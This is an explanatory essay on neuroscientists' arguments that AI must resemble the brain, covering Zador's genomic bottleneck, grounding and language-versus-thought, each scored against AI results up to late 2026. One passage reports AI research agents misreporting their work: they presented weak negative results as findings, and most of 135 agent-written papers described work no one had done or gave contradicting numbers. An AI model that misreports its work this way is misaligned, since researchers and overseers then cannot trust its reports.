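# Neuroscientists' claims that AI must resemble the brain to reach general intelligence, and how they fared

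## What was claimed, and what AI could do by the end of 2026

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples, and nearly all AI systems in wide use today use them. Their inventors took the basic idea from the brain. In the early 2010s, "deep" networks, which have many layers, began to beat other methods at recognizing images and speech. Many neuroscientists responded that the approach would fall short of general intelligence, roughly the ability to do the full range of cognitive tasks that people can do, because brains have something these networks lack. They disagreed about what it was. Candidates included wiring that the genome sets before birth, a body, the elaborate branching of single neurons, two memory systems that work at different speeds, internal maps for planning, a need to act on the world, and a need to stay alive.

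Many of these arguments included or implied predictions, and by December 2026 a good number of those predictions could be checked. Checking them requires some knowledge of how the networks work.

### Units, transformers and training

A network consists of units, simple stand-ins for nerve cells. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. Neuroscientists call this a point neuron, because it treats the whole cell as a single point where all the inputs meet. For example, a unit with the inputs 1.0, 0.5 and 2.0 and the weights 0.4, −1.0 and 0.3 has a weighted sum of 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.5. A common function leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the unit puts out 0.5. If the second input were 2.0 instead of 0.5, the sum would be −1.0 and the output 0.

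If the right output for the original inputs was 0.7, the unit fell short by 0.2. Training then changes each weight in proportion to that error and to the input it multiplies. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.42, −0.99 and 0.34, and the same inputs now give 0.605. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates the corresponding change for every weight in a network of many layers, including large networks with billions of weights.

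The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, is the network design behind large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. The program first cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. From each list the network computes three more: a query, a key and a value. It then compares a token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and turns the resulting scores into shares that add up to one. The token takes in a mixture of the values in those proportions. For a query q, keys kⱼ and values vⱼ, with d numbers in each key, the rule is

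output = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d).

If two tokens have scaled scores of 2 and 0, their shares are about 0.88 and 0.12. This step is called attention. Point neurons then process each token's list separately, and the network repeats both steps many times. At the end, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 0.05 gives 3.0. The text supplies the answers, so nobody has to label it. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model produces whole answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For a math problem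 with a known answer, the reward can be as simple as 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

### Why the transformer counts as unlike the brain

A transformer is a brain-unlike architecture, meaning a design that omits mechanisms neuroscientists consider central to brains. A biological neuron receives its inputs on branching dendrites, which do some computing themselves, and sends signals as brief electrical spikes. A transformer's units have neither dendrites nor spikes. The cortex is full of loops, while a transformer processes each token through its layers in a single direction. Its weights normally stay fixed after training, whereas synapses keep changing for life. A transformer can also look up the exact wording of any earlier part of the text it is given, across many pages, and nobody has found a store like that in an animal.

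Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, is a leading advocate of NeuroAI, research that uses neuroscience to improve AI and AI to study brains. In November 2024 he conceded to Middlebrooks (2024), in *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, that transformers are "almost a counterexample to the successes of NeuroAI". He saw very little in them that he would expect to find in a brain, and attributed their success to how well they suit GPUs, the chips that do most of AI's arithmetic. GPUs are fast when they can do many multiplications in parallel. Earlier language networks read a passage one word at a time, so each step had to wait for the one before, but a transformer in training can process every position in the passage at once.

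Hardware explains how companies could afford to train such large models, but not why predicting text should yield so many abilities, which surprised Zador as much as anyone. Still, if the transformer owes its success to GPUs, as he conceded, then it can do what it does without closely resembling a brain.

Zador could point to cases where neuroscience had helped AI. Starting in the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge at a particular place and angle, and others that respond to an edge at a particular angle anywhere in a wider area. Kunihiko Fukushima built these two stages into the neocognitron, a pattern-recognition program of 1980. The convolutional networks that set off the deep learning boom in 2012 descend from it. They slide the same small set of weights across the whole image, so they can detect a feature wherever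 it appears.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who did most to found reinforcement learning, drew on psychologists' theories of how animals learn from reward. Neuroscientists showed only in the 1990s that dopamine cells in monkeys fire much like the error signal in reinforcement learning algorithms, so the brain research came second. Still, Zador recalled to Middlebrooks that in the late 1980s computational neuroscience and artificial neural networks were more or less one field. Neuroscientists therefore had some historical grounds for expecting the next advance to come from studying the brain too.

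### Four kinds of claim

Neuroscientists who say that AI needs some feature of the brain may mean different things. A necessity claim is that AI cannot reach some ability without the feature. A forecast of a stall is that progress with existing methods will level off before some point. An efficiency claim is that the feature would let AI get there with less data, energy or computation. Middlebrooks, for example, introduced Zador as looking to development and evolution for better use of data and to spikes for saving energy, which are both efficiency claims. A claim about definition is that a machine without the feature does not deserve to be called intelligent, whatever it can do.

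One sentence can contain all of these. Suppose a neuroscientist wrote in 2019, "Without something like dreaming, neural networks will never get to real intelligence about chemistry." Suppose also that by 2026 a network with nothing like dreaming answers chemistry questions as well as professors do, after reading thousands of times more text than any professor has.

| Reading | What the sentence asserts | Score |
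|---|---|---|
| Necessity | No network can answer chemistry questions as well as professors unless it dreams | Wrong: one does |
| Forecast of a stall | Networks' results in chemistry will level off below the professors' | Wrong: they reached the professors' level |
| Efficiency | A network that dreamed would need to read less | Open, and the enormous reading list fits it |
| The word | Good answers without dreaming are not "real intelligence" | No exam result bears on it |

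The necessity claim and the forecast get the same score here, but whether the forecast came true doesn't settle whether the necessity claim is correct. If engineers had added a dreaming phase in 2023 and the good results had followed, the forecast would have been wrong, but this would not have counted against the necessity claim. Nor would the necessity claim have gained support if the forecast had come true only because the money ran out in 2021 and progress stopped.

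Claims about what the word "intelligent" means have some value, since people may care a great deal about what they call intelligent. The problem is when an author claims that a machine must resemble the brain to have some ability, then years later, after machines have acquired that ability, defends the claim as one about the word.

The score of each claim depends on what the author wrote, when they wrote it, which ability they named, and whether an AI system has reached that ability. An author who wrote "may" made a weaker prediction than one who wrote "cannot". An author who named no ability made no prediction that anyone can check, however confident the tone. If a claim says that an ability requires a particular brain mechanism, one system that has the ability without the mechanism refutes it. Failures up to December 2026 cannot prove such a claim, because a later system might succeed,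 so the best possible score is that nothing has contradicted it yet.

### Mathematics, science and exams in late 2026

In the same 2024 interview, Zador said that ChatGPT "literally can't do arithmetic". He did not count this against the program, because people can also add large numbers only by following a procedure. In 2026, a language model helped settle the most famous open problem in mathematics.

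Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed among the whole numbers, in 1859. For more than 160 years, mathematicians failed to prove it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, released a proof. "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis," he wrote in a statement that Yates (2026) quoted the same day in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*.

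Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper in English. Lean is a programming language for mathematical arguments in which a computer can check that every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

A proof too long for anyone to read could prove something slightly different from what its title states, so the volunteers who checked this one began by checking its statement. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Lean's shared library of mathematics, Mathlib, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several proof checkers in different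 programming languages then accepted the proof, and two of those checkers have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Sutherland's log of the checks, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), records that all 175,187 modules compiled without error and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

By Alpöge's account, summarized in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge chose where to look, first in an easier setting and then in one where two ideas might combine, and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. This disproves the claim that a language model could never supply a decisive idea in serious mathematics, but not the weaker claim that it could not do such work without a human guide, because Alpöge guided the search.

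Claude had much less guidance with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had led a community effort since 2024 to formalize the theorem, which means writing a proof of it that a computer can check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude did this in 11 days, largely on its own, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines of Lean. Buzzard offered congratulations in Xena's *FLT* (2026), noting that Claude had followed an exposition from 1995, not the more modern proof that he was formalizing. So the main ideas were human and three decades old, and Claude worked them out in full without a gap. By November a newer model had formalized the theorem in 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Claude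 Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). During testing, the same model solved two open problems in black hole physics and designed three working electronic devices from scratch.

Scores on written exams have climbed too. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI put together Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic disciplines, when models had begun to do too well on older tests. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025), every model they tested got less than 10% of the questions right. The best scores rose several-fold by the end of that year.

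### Tasks that nobody can check automatically

Exam answers can be checked against a key, and the proof checker Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. Mathematicians have come to rely on Lean's verdicts themselves. A September 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity described researchers using Lean to time-stamp their claim to a theorem before writing it up properly, and mentioned one who held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it.

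Much intellectual work has no such check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check, and its performance on open-ended ones. One plausible reason is that reinforcement learning needs a reward. A proof checker can easily and reliably supply millions of rewards, but no comparable tool exists for judging whether a research question was worth asking.

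Some of their evidence comes from an experiment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers and gave each to an AI agent (a model that works through a long task on a computer by itself), with six days, $3,000 of model use and further credit for computing. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

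The logs show that the agents tested sensible hypotheses on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, then presented the weak negative results as findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. When automated reviewers criticized the design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it, and they finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that a machine had written them. But a second model repeated one of the two tasks and failed in nearly all the same ways.

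In a larger test with worse results, Welleck (2026, *Into the Unknown*) had nine agents each write 15 follow-up papers on research directions that scientists at US national laboratories had not yet published. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions the scientists had set, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that no one had done or gave numbers that contradicted the record.

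Whether a task is verifiable cannot fully explain how well agents do, though. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Success could be measured, but the best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's gains. The Riemann proof also doesn't fit neatly into a division between verifiable and unverifiable tasks. Lean could check the finished argument, but before that someone had to judge which ideas were worth pursuing, and Alpöge did a good part of that judging. In all these cases, the agents seem to be weak at choosing a promising direction and knowing when to give up on a bad one.

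Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, reached much the same conclusion about political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Agents can, however, complete some long, messy jobs. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into the App Store with only one human intervention, which was avoidable.

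How well a neuroscientist's prediction fared can therefore depend on which ability they happened to name. In 2019, "solve hard mathematical problems" and "do good research" may have sounded like much the same thing, but by the end of 2026 AI's ability to do one was very different from its ability to do the other.

There seems to be good evidence of a gap, but it is harder to show that the gap is growing. That would require running the same open-ended test at two dates, and these tests are new and differ from one another. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat theirs with better models. Hall and Myers cite an analysis with the opposite result. By its measure, AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and already exceeds that of human experts.

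## Anthony Zador's argument from innate wiring

In 2019, the networks that had made deep learning famous still learned mostly from examples that people had labeled. One program that answered questions about pictures had trained on more than ten million questions with their answers. A child would have to ask a question about every three seconds, day and night, to get that many answers in a year. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, used a similar comparison to argue that AI researchers were looking for the brain's advantage in the wrong place. Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, two founders of deep learning, expected to find it in unsupervised learning, which picks out patterns in data without labels. The slides for one of Zador's talks included the line "Animal learning is no better than machine learning." Zador thought that animals do not learn most of what they do by any method,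 because the wiring for it is already there at birth.

### What newborn animals can do

Zador began by noting how soon animals can look after themselves. Colts walk a few hours after birth, squirrels only months old leap between trees, and spiders hunt without practice. Even a very clever learning method would have little experience to learn from in so short a time. Deer mice provide more direct evidence of innate behavior. Closely related species dig burrows of different lengths and layouts, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

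Zador argued that evolution should favor innate abilities. Suppose two species are equally competent as adults, but one has 98% of that competence at birth while the other has 50% and needs a month to catch up. More of the first species will survive that month and they will breed sooner, so they will displace the second. Learning is advantageous when the world changes too fast for evolution to keep up. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the groves are.

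Most behavior mixes innate wiring and learning. Rats have place cells, neurons that fire when the animal is at a particular spot, and these form the first time a pup explores outside the nest. Which cell fires at which spot depends on the environment, so the rat inherits the ability to make maps but learns the map of each environment.

Researchers still dispute how much of behavior is innate. In the 2024 interview, Middlebrooks brought up Justin Wood, who raises newly hatched chicks in automated boxes that control everything they see. Wood initially believed in innate knowledge, but his results convinced him that animals learn everything. Zador said that Wood was wrong, but admitted to not knowing the work. Humans are also harder for Zador's argument to explain, since they take about a year to walk. Zador guessed that children who could stand earlier would have got themselves killed.

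### The genome calculation

If a newborn's abilities are in its wiring, it must inherit the instructions for that wiring, and Zador asked whether the genome is large enough to hold them. The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is large enough, with a capacity of around 200 million bits. The worm has 302 neurons, so a complete table of which neuron connects to which has 302², or about 91,000, entries.

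The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides. Each is one of four types, so it can carry 2 bits. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, or at least 10¹⁴ synapses in total. To encode a synapse, the genome would have to specify which of the 10¹¹ neurons it connects to, and that takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits.

Genome: 3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 0.75 gigabytes

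Wiring list: 10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

Ratio: 3.7 × 10¹⁵ / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 620,000

Zador wrote that the genome is "at least six orders of magnitude too small", which means a factor of a million or more. These numbers give slightly less than a million, but they would reach it if the average neuron had about 1,600 synapses, which is compatible with "more than" a thousand. Zador's group later put the gap at five to six orders of magnitude. *Lost in translation* allows only one bit per synapse, which lowers the ratio to about 17,000. By any of these estimates, the genome is too small to list the brain's connections, so it must contain rules for making them, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbors".

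The calculation does not show that the rules account for most behavior, and one could even use it to argue the opposite. If less than a gigabyte of instructions goes into building a brain, most of the detail in an adult brain must come from experience or from chance events during growth. The case for innate behavior still depends on the examples of the colts and the deer mice.

### Why a small genome might be an advantage

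Zador suggested that the genome's lack of space might be useful, because a system with too much freedom to fit its data tends to fit the accidents in them. For example, most people expect the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 to continue with 10, following the rule 2n, but the formula 2n + (4/3)(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4) also fits those four numbers and gives 42 next. Choosing between the rules requires something beyond the data, such as a preference for simple rules. Machine learning researchers call a restriction that imposes such a preference a regularizer. A genome with no room for the particulars of any ancestor's life would have to keep the rules that worked in many lives, a restriction Zador called the genomic bottleneck.

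Zador noted that one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours. He argued that human genomes could therefore have been larger, and that perhaps their size is "a feature rather than a bug". The lungfish is weak evidence for this, since most of its extra DNA is repetitive.

Five years later, Zador and three colleagues tested the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024). They used a small network as the "genome" of a large one. Each unit in the large network has a binary label, ten digits long in the simplest experiment. The small network takes the labels of two units and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Running it once for every pair of units gives all the weights of the large network.

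The large network trains on its task for a while, and the small one then trains to reproduce the resulting weights. The large network starts its next round from this imperfect copy. After 500 rounds on each image task, the researchers generated a large network from the small one and tested it before training it on the task.

| Task | Weights in large network | Compression | Correct before practice | Correct after ordinary training |
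|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small color photos | 1,369,738 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% on either task. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, the digit network did no better than guessing, so its original score came from the arrangement of the weights. In two Atari games, networks with about 3 million weights played almost as well from the first episode as fully trained networks. In one of the games, this remained true at up to about 3,500-fold compression.

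The best evidence that compression acts as a regularizer came from a simulated cheetah. Ordinary networks often learned to move it forward by tumbling or sliding on its back, which earned as much reward as running. Networks generated from a small "genome" made it run normally. When the researchers increased gravity by half, these networks adapted faster because they had no odd gaits to unlearn. But the cheetah's network had only 6,092 weights, and the compression was only 4.9-fold.

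Results were mixed when networks had to move to a new task. Digit networks that switched to pictures of clothing learned a little more slowly than networks trained from scratch. Photo networks that switched to house numbers did as well as networks given a direct copy of all the original weights, though they received 92 times fewer values. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50% correct after 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for direct copying.

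In 2019 Zador had presented the bottleneck as a path to networks "capable of rapid learning". On the photo task, the compressed networks performed better than ordinary ones at the start, but then learned at the same rate. The method also did not reduce the total amount of training, because the researchers had to train the large network repeatedly to find the small one. They did demonstrate that a small set of numbers can store a good starting point.

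They also worked at a small scale. Large language models have thousands of times more weights than the biggest network they described in detail. In Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours*, co-author Alexei Koulakov estimated that the genome compresses the cortex about 400,000-fold, which no technology can match yet. The study's first author, Sergey Shuvaev, proposed a more modest use, in which a phone could unpack a large language model one layer at a time.

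### Can AI skip growing up?

A small network that generates the weights of a large one does not model how every brain grows from a single cell. Peter Robin Hiesinger, a neurobiologist at the Free University of Berlin, argues that this growth is indispensable. The genome contains instructions whose results appear only as the brain grows, not a picture of the finished brain, and growth takes time and energy. In its summary of Hiesinger's 2021 book, *The Self-Assembling Brain*, Princeton University Press writes that the self-assembling brain "knows no shortcuts". According to the notes to Brain Inspired's *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger* (2022), nobody will create anything close to human-like intelligence without such a process.

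Whether language models count against Hiesinger's claim depends on what qualifies as growth. Training a model also takes a great deal of time and energy, and no one knows how to write down the final weights without training. If that qualifies, language models already meet the condition, and the claim rules out very little. If growth means adding units and connections the way an embryo does, language models show that many human abilities do not require it. Anyone with a trained network can also copy it in minutes, a shortcut that biology lacks.

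Zador told Middlebrooks that he and Hiesinger were "100% aligned" on the need to study development. He pointed out that a Chihuahua and a Great Dane have nearly the same instructions for building a brain, yet their brains learn to control bodies that differ in weight almost a hundredfold. In his group's simulations, changing an agent's body by 10 or 20% broke its control. His argument was about efficiency. He wanted to work out the right sequence of lessons once and reuse it for every new body, rather than have robots that grow up.

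Researchers have since tried several kinds of growth rules. In *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability*, Lachi, Huang and colleagues (2024) simulated a genome that sets only the probability that one type of cell connects to another. Individuals with the same genome therefore differ, and the researchers used the model to study when that variety is an advantage. Stan Kerstjens, a postdoctoral researcher in Zador's laboratory, has a theory of how cells in a growing brain end up in the right place. According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *A new theory of brain development*, cells that descend from a common ancestor tend to stay near one another, so a cell's ancestry indicates its position even where chemical signals can't reach. Gene activity in mice and zebrafish fits the theory, but its use for AI is so far only a suggestion.

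Other groups have grown working networks. *Structure as Computation* (2026) started with one simulated stem cell and fixed rules based on gene activity in the mouse cortex. The stem cell gave rise to 5,000 cells, of which only 85 became mature neurons, and the resulting network quickly learned to handle images. In *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026), networks grown from a compact genome had an 8.4-fold advantage in competence over randomly wired ones. That experiment did not include compact genomes that skip growth, so it can't show whether growth caused the advantage.

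Compact rules can apparently do a lot without growth. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) used a small network to generate the connections of a larger one, as Shuvaev and colleagues had, and solved short-term memory puzzles with orders of magnitude fewer trained parameters. *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026) addressed a problem that only growing systems have, which is how to keep performing while the network changes size. It tested its compact generator on two simulated nervous systems, one loosely modeled on a young fish. These are all small demonstrations, and none tests whether AI needs growth to reach general intelligence.

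### Scoring the 2019 statements about AI

Zador's paper is mainly about animals, but it contains several statements about machines that one can compare with what happened.

| What Zador wrote in 2019 | Kind of statement | Score in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In language, reasoning and common sense, networks cannot approach a four-year-old | Description of 2019 | Fair then, no longer true |
| Nobody can build a machine that builds a nest, stalks prey or loads a dishwasher | Description of 2019 | Not a forecast |
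| Scaling up current approaches does not appear likely to reach the intelligence of a dog, a mouse or a spider | Hedged forecast of a stall | Open for physical skills; a poor guide to language and reasoning |
| A powerful unsupervised algorithm, if one exists, would be the foundation of the next generation of networks | Conditional forecast | Right |
| A network facing a new problem should build on solutions to earlier, related ones | Recommendation | Right, and now standard practice |
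| "Only a machine structured similarly to a brain" can match human capacities | Necessity claim | Wrong for many single capacities, not yet contradicted for all of them together |

Zador's remark about unsupervised learning deserves more credit than it usually gets. He doubted that animals rely on it much, but he said no known principle ruled out a far better algorithm. Predicting the next token is unsupervised in his sense, since nobody labels the text, and the next generation of AI did grow out of it. Companies also now build on earlier solutions, as he advised, by pretraining a model once and then adapting it to many uses.

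The comparison with a four-year-old soon became outdated. By 2024 Zador agreed that ChatGPT could give a reasonable answer to almost any question put in words. Until the week he tried it, he had insisted that no language model would be any good without a connection to the physical world. A model that can write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, largely on its own, reasons far better than a four-year-old.

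Zador's claims about scaling are harder to score because he used animals as the benchmark, and animals are good at moving, hunting and building. He also expected human intelligence to be a small step once machines reached the level of a mouse, but AI began doing advanced mathematics without first matching a mouse's abilities. He made a narrower prediction to Middlebrooks, that without really new ideas, current methods "may asymptote" before they get where their developers want. That prediction cannot be proved wrong, because he gave no date and named no ability.

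Blake Richards of McGill University, who works with Zador on the bottleneck, made a bolder forecast. In *Why AI needs a genome*, an undated Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory article written after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, he expected AI to hit an energy limit before it reached Einstein's level. He took a concern about the efficiency of training and predicted from it that progress would stall, but there was no sign of a stall by the end of 2026.

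### Evolution's share of the work

The weakest point in the argument that AI must resemble the brain appears in Zador's own paper. An animal benefits from evolution over hundreds of millions of years and then from learning over its lifetime. A network with random starting weights has had neither, so its training must substitute for both. Zador suggested that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for this training as supervised learning, and added that this artificial evolution might be much faster than natural evolution.

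If so, a child's few examples and a network's millions are not directly comparable, because the network's data also have to replace what the child inherited. If training can replace it, innate wiring is a head start that a machine with enough data can do without. The argument therefore supports the claim that innate wiring makes learning more efficient, but not the claim that a machine needs it to reach the same abilities.

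Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, came to a similar view through engineering. In October 2025, he told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that a zebra runs after its mother minutes after birth, and that reinforcement learning doesn't explain this. AI companies can't rerun evolution, so they train networks to imitate documents from the internet. He called this pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point from which further learning works.

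The two starting points differ greatly in size. A child who hears 20,000 words a day will hear 73 million in ten years. Meta's 2024 model Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, the figure Patel used. At three-quarters of a word per token, its training data contained about 150,000 times as many words as the child heard. This count leaves out what the child sees, touches and does, as well as what it inherits. But the human genome fits in 0.75 gigabytes, while the 70 billion weights of one version of Llama 3 take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. So evolution can't have given the child nearly as many facts as pretraining gives a model.

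Patel himself raised this objection, that evolution seems to supply a way of learning while pretraining supplies knowledge. Karpathy replied that pretraining does both, because a network learning to predict text picks up facts and also develops general procedures for solving problems. He suspected that the facts get in the way, and wanted researchers to strip most of them out and keep a "cognitive core". Zador similarly hoped that compressing a network through the bottleneck would discard the particulars and preserve what is generally useful.

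In Patel's *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Adam Marblestone, a former neuroscience researcher at Google DeepMind, proposed that evolution used the genome's limited space mainly to store reward functions, not the wiring of the parts that learn. Reward functions are the rules that determine what counts as good or bad for the animal. He drew on the work of Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a steering subsystem of older regions with innate reactions.

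Fear of spiders might arise this way. The steering subsystem has a crude detector for small dark things that skitter toward the body, and the detector triggers a flinch. Part of the amygdala learns to predict the flinch from anything the cortex has learned, including the word "spider". After that, hearing that there is a spider on your back is enough to alarm you. The genome doesn't have to encode a concept of a spider, only the detector and a rule for training the predictor. Patel observed that a reward function can be a single line of computer code, so a thousand of them would fit easily in a genome.

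Surveys of cell types in the mouse brain give this some support. They find many more specialized types in the steering regions than in the cortex, as one would expect if evolution wired the steering regions reaction by reaction and left the cortex to learn. Marblestone stressed that he did not know whether the theory was right. If it is, it still supports only a claim about efficiency, that engineers who want machines to learn from less data would gain more from working on what they reward than from copying the cortex's wiring.

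Inefficiency can still stop a project when the data run out. People have written down trillions of words, but the internet doesn't contain what animals evolved for controlling their bodies. Zador made roughly this point to Middlebrooks when he said that language is at most a million years old, and that what animals evolved in the 499 million years before that remains very hard for machines. For physical skills, then, innate structure might be necessary in practice until someone collects enough data or finds a substitute.

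### Birds and airplanes

In 2019 Zador responded to the argument that AI can ignore the brain because airplanes fly without flapping their wings. An airplane flies faster, higher and farther than any bird, he noted, but it can't dive into the water for a fish or swoop silently from a tree to catch a mouse. He argued that people who ask for general intelligence want the particular set of things that humans can do. He compared this to wanting a bird rather than an airplane, and concluded that people who want such an AI should study the brain.

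Zador is right that "general" intelligence is defined by human abilities, but this doesn't settle how a machine must be built to match them. A pocket calculator gives the same sums as an accountant and works quite differently inside. To conclude that AI must be built as we are, one also needs the premise that no other structure can produce the same behavior, and Zador did not argue for it.

Language models cast doubt on that premise because their human-like qualities come from their data. People wrote the text they train on, so a network that learns to predict what a person would say next can come to reason and write in recognizably human ways with very little of a brain's structure. In an essay that MarketNews reposted, Karpathy called such systems ghosts and wondered whether they might be to animals what planes are to birds, permanently different but still able to change the world.

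Imitation has limits that favor Zador's argument. It can convey only what is in the record, and a written description of swooping on a mouse leaves out nearly everything the owl's muscles do. The machine in the bird example must also be quiet, light and energy-efficient. The more such physical conditions a task has, the fewer designs will satisfy them, and the more likely a good design is to resemble the animal's.

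In the 2024 interview, Zador also argued that AI should make the same kinds of mistakes as people. A self-driving car might have fewer accidents than human drivers on average but occasionally hit a child whom any person would have seen. He said people would not accept that, so the car has to fail in the ways we fail, and its inner workings should therefore match ours as closely as possible. This may be a good reason to want machines that resemble brains, but it doesn't show that other machines will fall short of human ability, because the car in his example already has fewer accidents than human drivers.

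## The prediction that language models would fail without grounding

Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Zador also expected language models to fail because they lacked grounding, the connection of words to perception and action. A child learns "hot" near a stove and "heavy" by lifting things, whereas a language model learns both words only from text. Zador told Middlebrooks he had believed that no large language model would be "any good at all without grounding". He had insisted that such models didn't work, even to people at DeepMind and Google who were already using them and told him they did. He has since acknowledged that he was wrong.

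This prediction is easier to judge than most in the debate because it held that grounding was necessary for even modest performance, and Zador, who made it, gave it up. He could have kept it to himself, since the only record of it is his own account two years later. Others were surprised too. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, a pioneer of neural networks, wrote in 2023 that it was as if "a space alien suddenly appeared", and *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, reports that longtime AI researchers were also astonished.

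Zador changed his mind gradually. He asked ChatGPT what the problem would be with making shoelaces out of uncooked spaghetti. He thought the question required some knowledge of the physical world, because dry spaghetti snaps when it bends and a lace has to bend to make a knot. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, failed, and Zador felt "pretty smug". GPT-4 then explained the problem at length, and by 2024 he could find no similar question that a model got wrong.

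The models still failed some puzzles. In an old riddle, a man has to get a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river without leaving the wrong pair alone together. When someone changed the terms, a model might still give the answer to the original riddle. The AI critic Gary Marcus has emphasized such errors, but Zador thought that many lazy people would make them too.

His new explanation was that language is "in some sense" a closed system, like arithmetic with integers. If you add, subtract or multiply two integers, you get another integer. Likewise, the answer to a question in words may depend only on other words. The comparison is loose, since you can know that every answer lies inside a system without knowing how to find it. It also leaves out where the words came from. People who had cooked spaghetti wrote about it, and their text carries some of what they learned by handling it, so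 even if someone has to handle spaghetti, the machine doesn't have to.

Zador gave up his claim about how well a model could handle language, but he held on to his view that language is "only a tiny bit of what we do".

### The evidence that language is not thought

Other neuroscientists accepted that language models were good at language but doubted that this would make them good at thinking. Their evidence came largely from Evelina Fedorenko's laboratory at MIT. In a statement for the workshop report *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), Fedorenko describes a network of areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes that handles language and is separate from the brain's systems for knowledge and reasoning.

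Brain imaging provides half of the case. Researchers first locate a person's language areas by comparing the brain's response to sentences with its response to something like strings of made-up words. They then give the same person a task without words and see whether those areas respond. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, dispute Fedorenko's conclusions but summarize her results as showing that the language network does not become active when people work with numbers, interpret actions or judge what someone else believes.

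The other half of the evidence comes from people with aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. According to Musser (2024), in *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works*, patients who can no longer speak after a stroke may still add numbers, play chess, compose music and communicate by gesture as well as before. If thinking took place in language, losing language should also destroy the ability to think.

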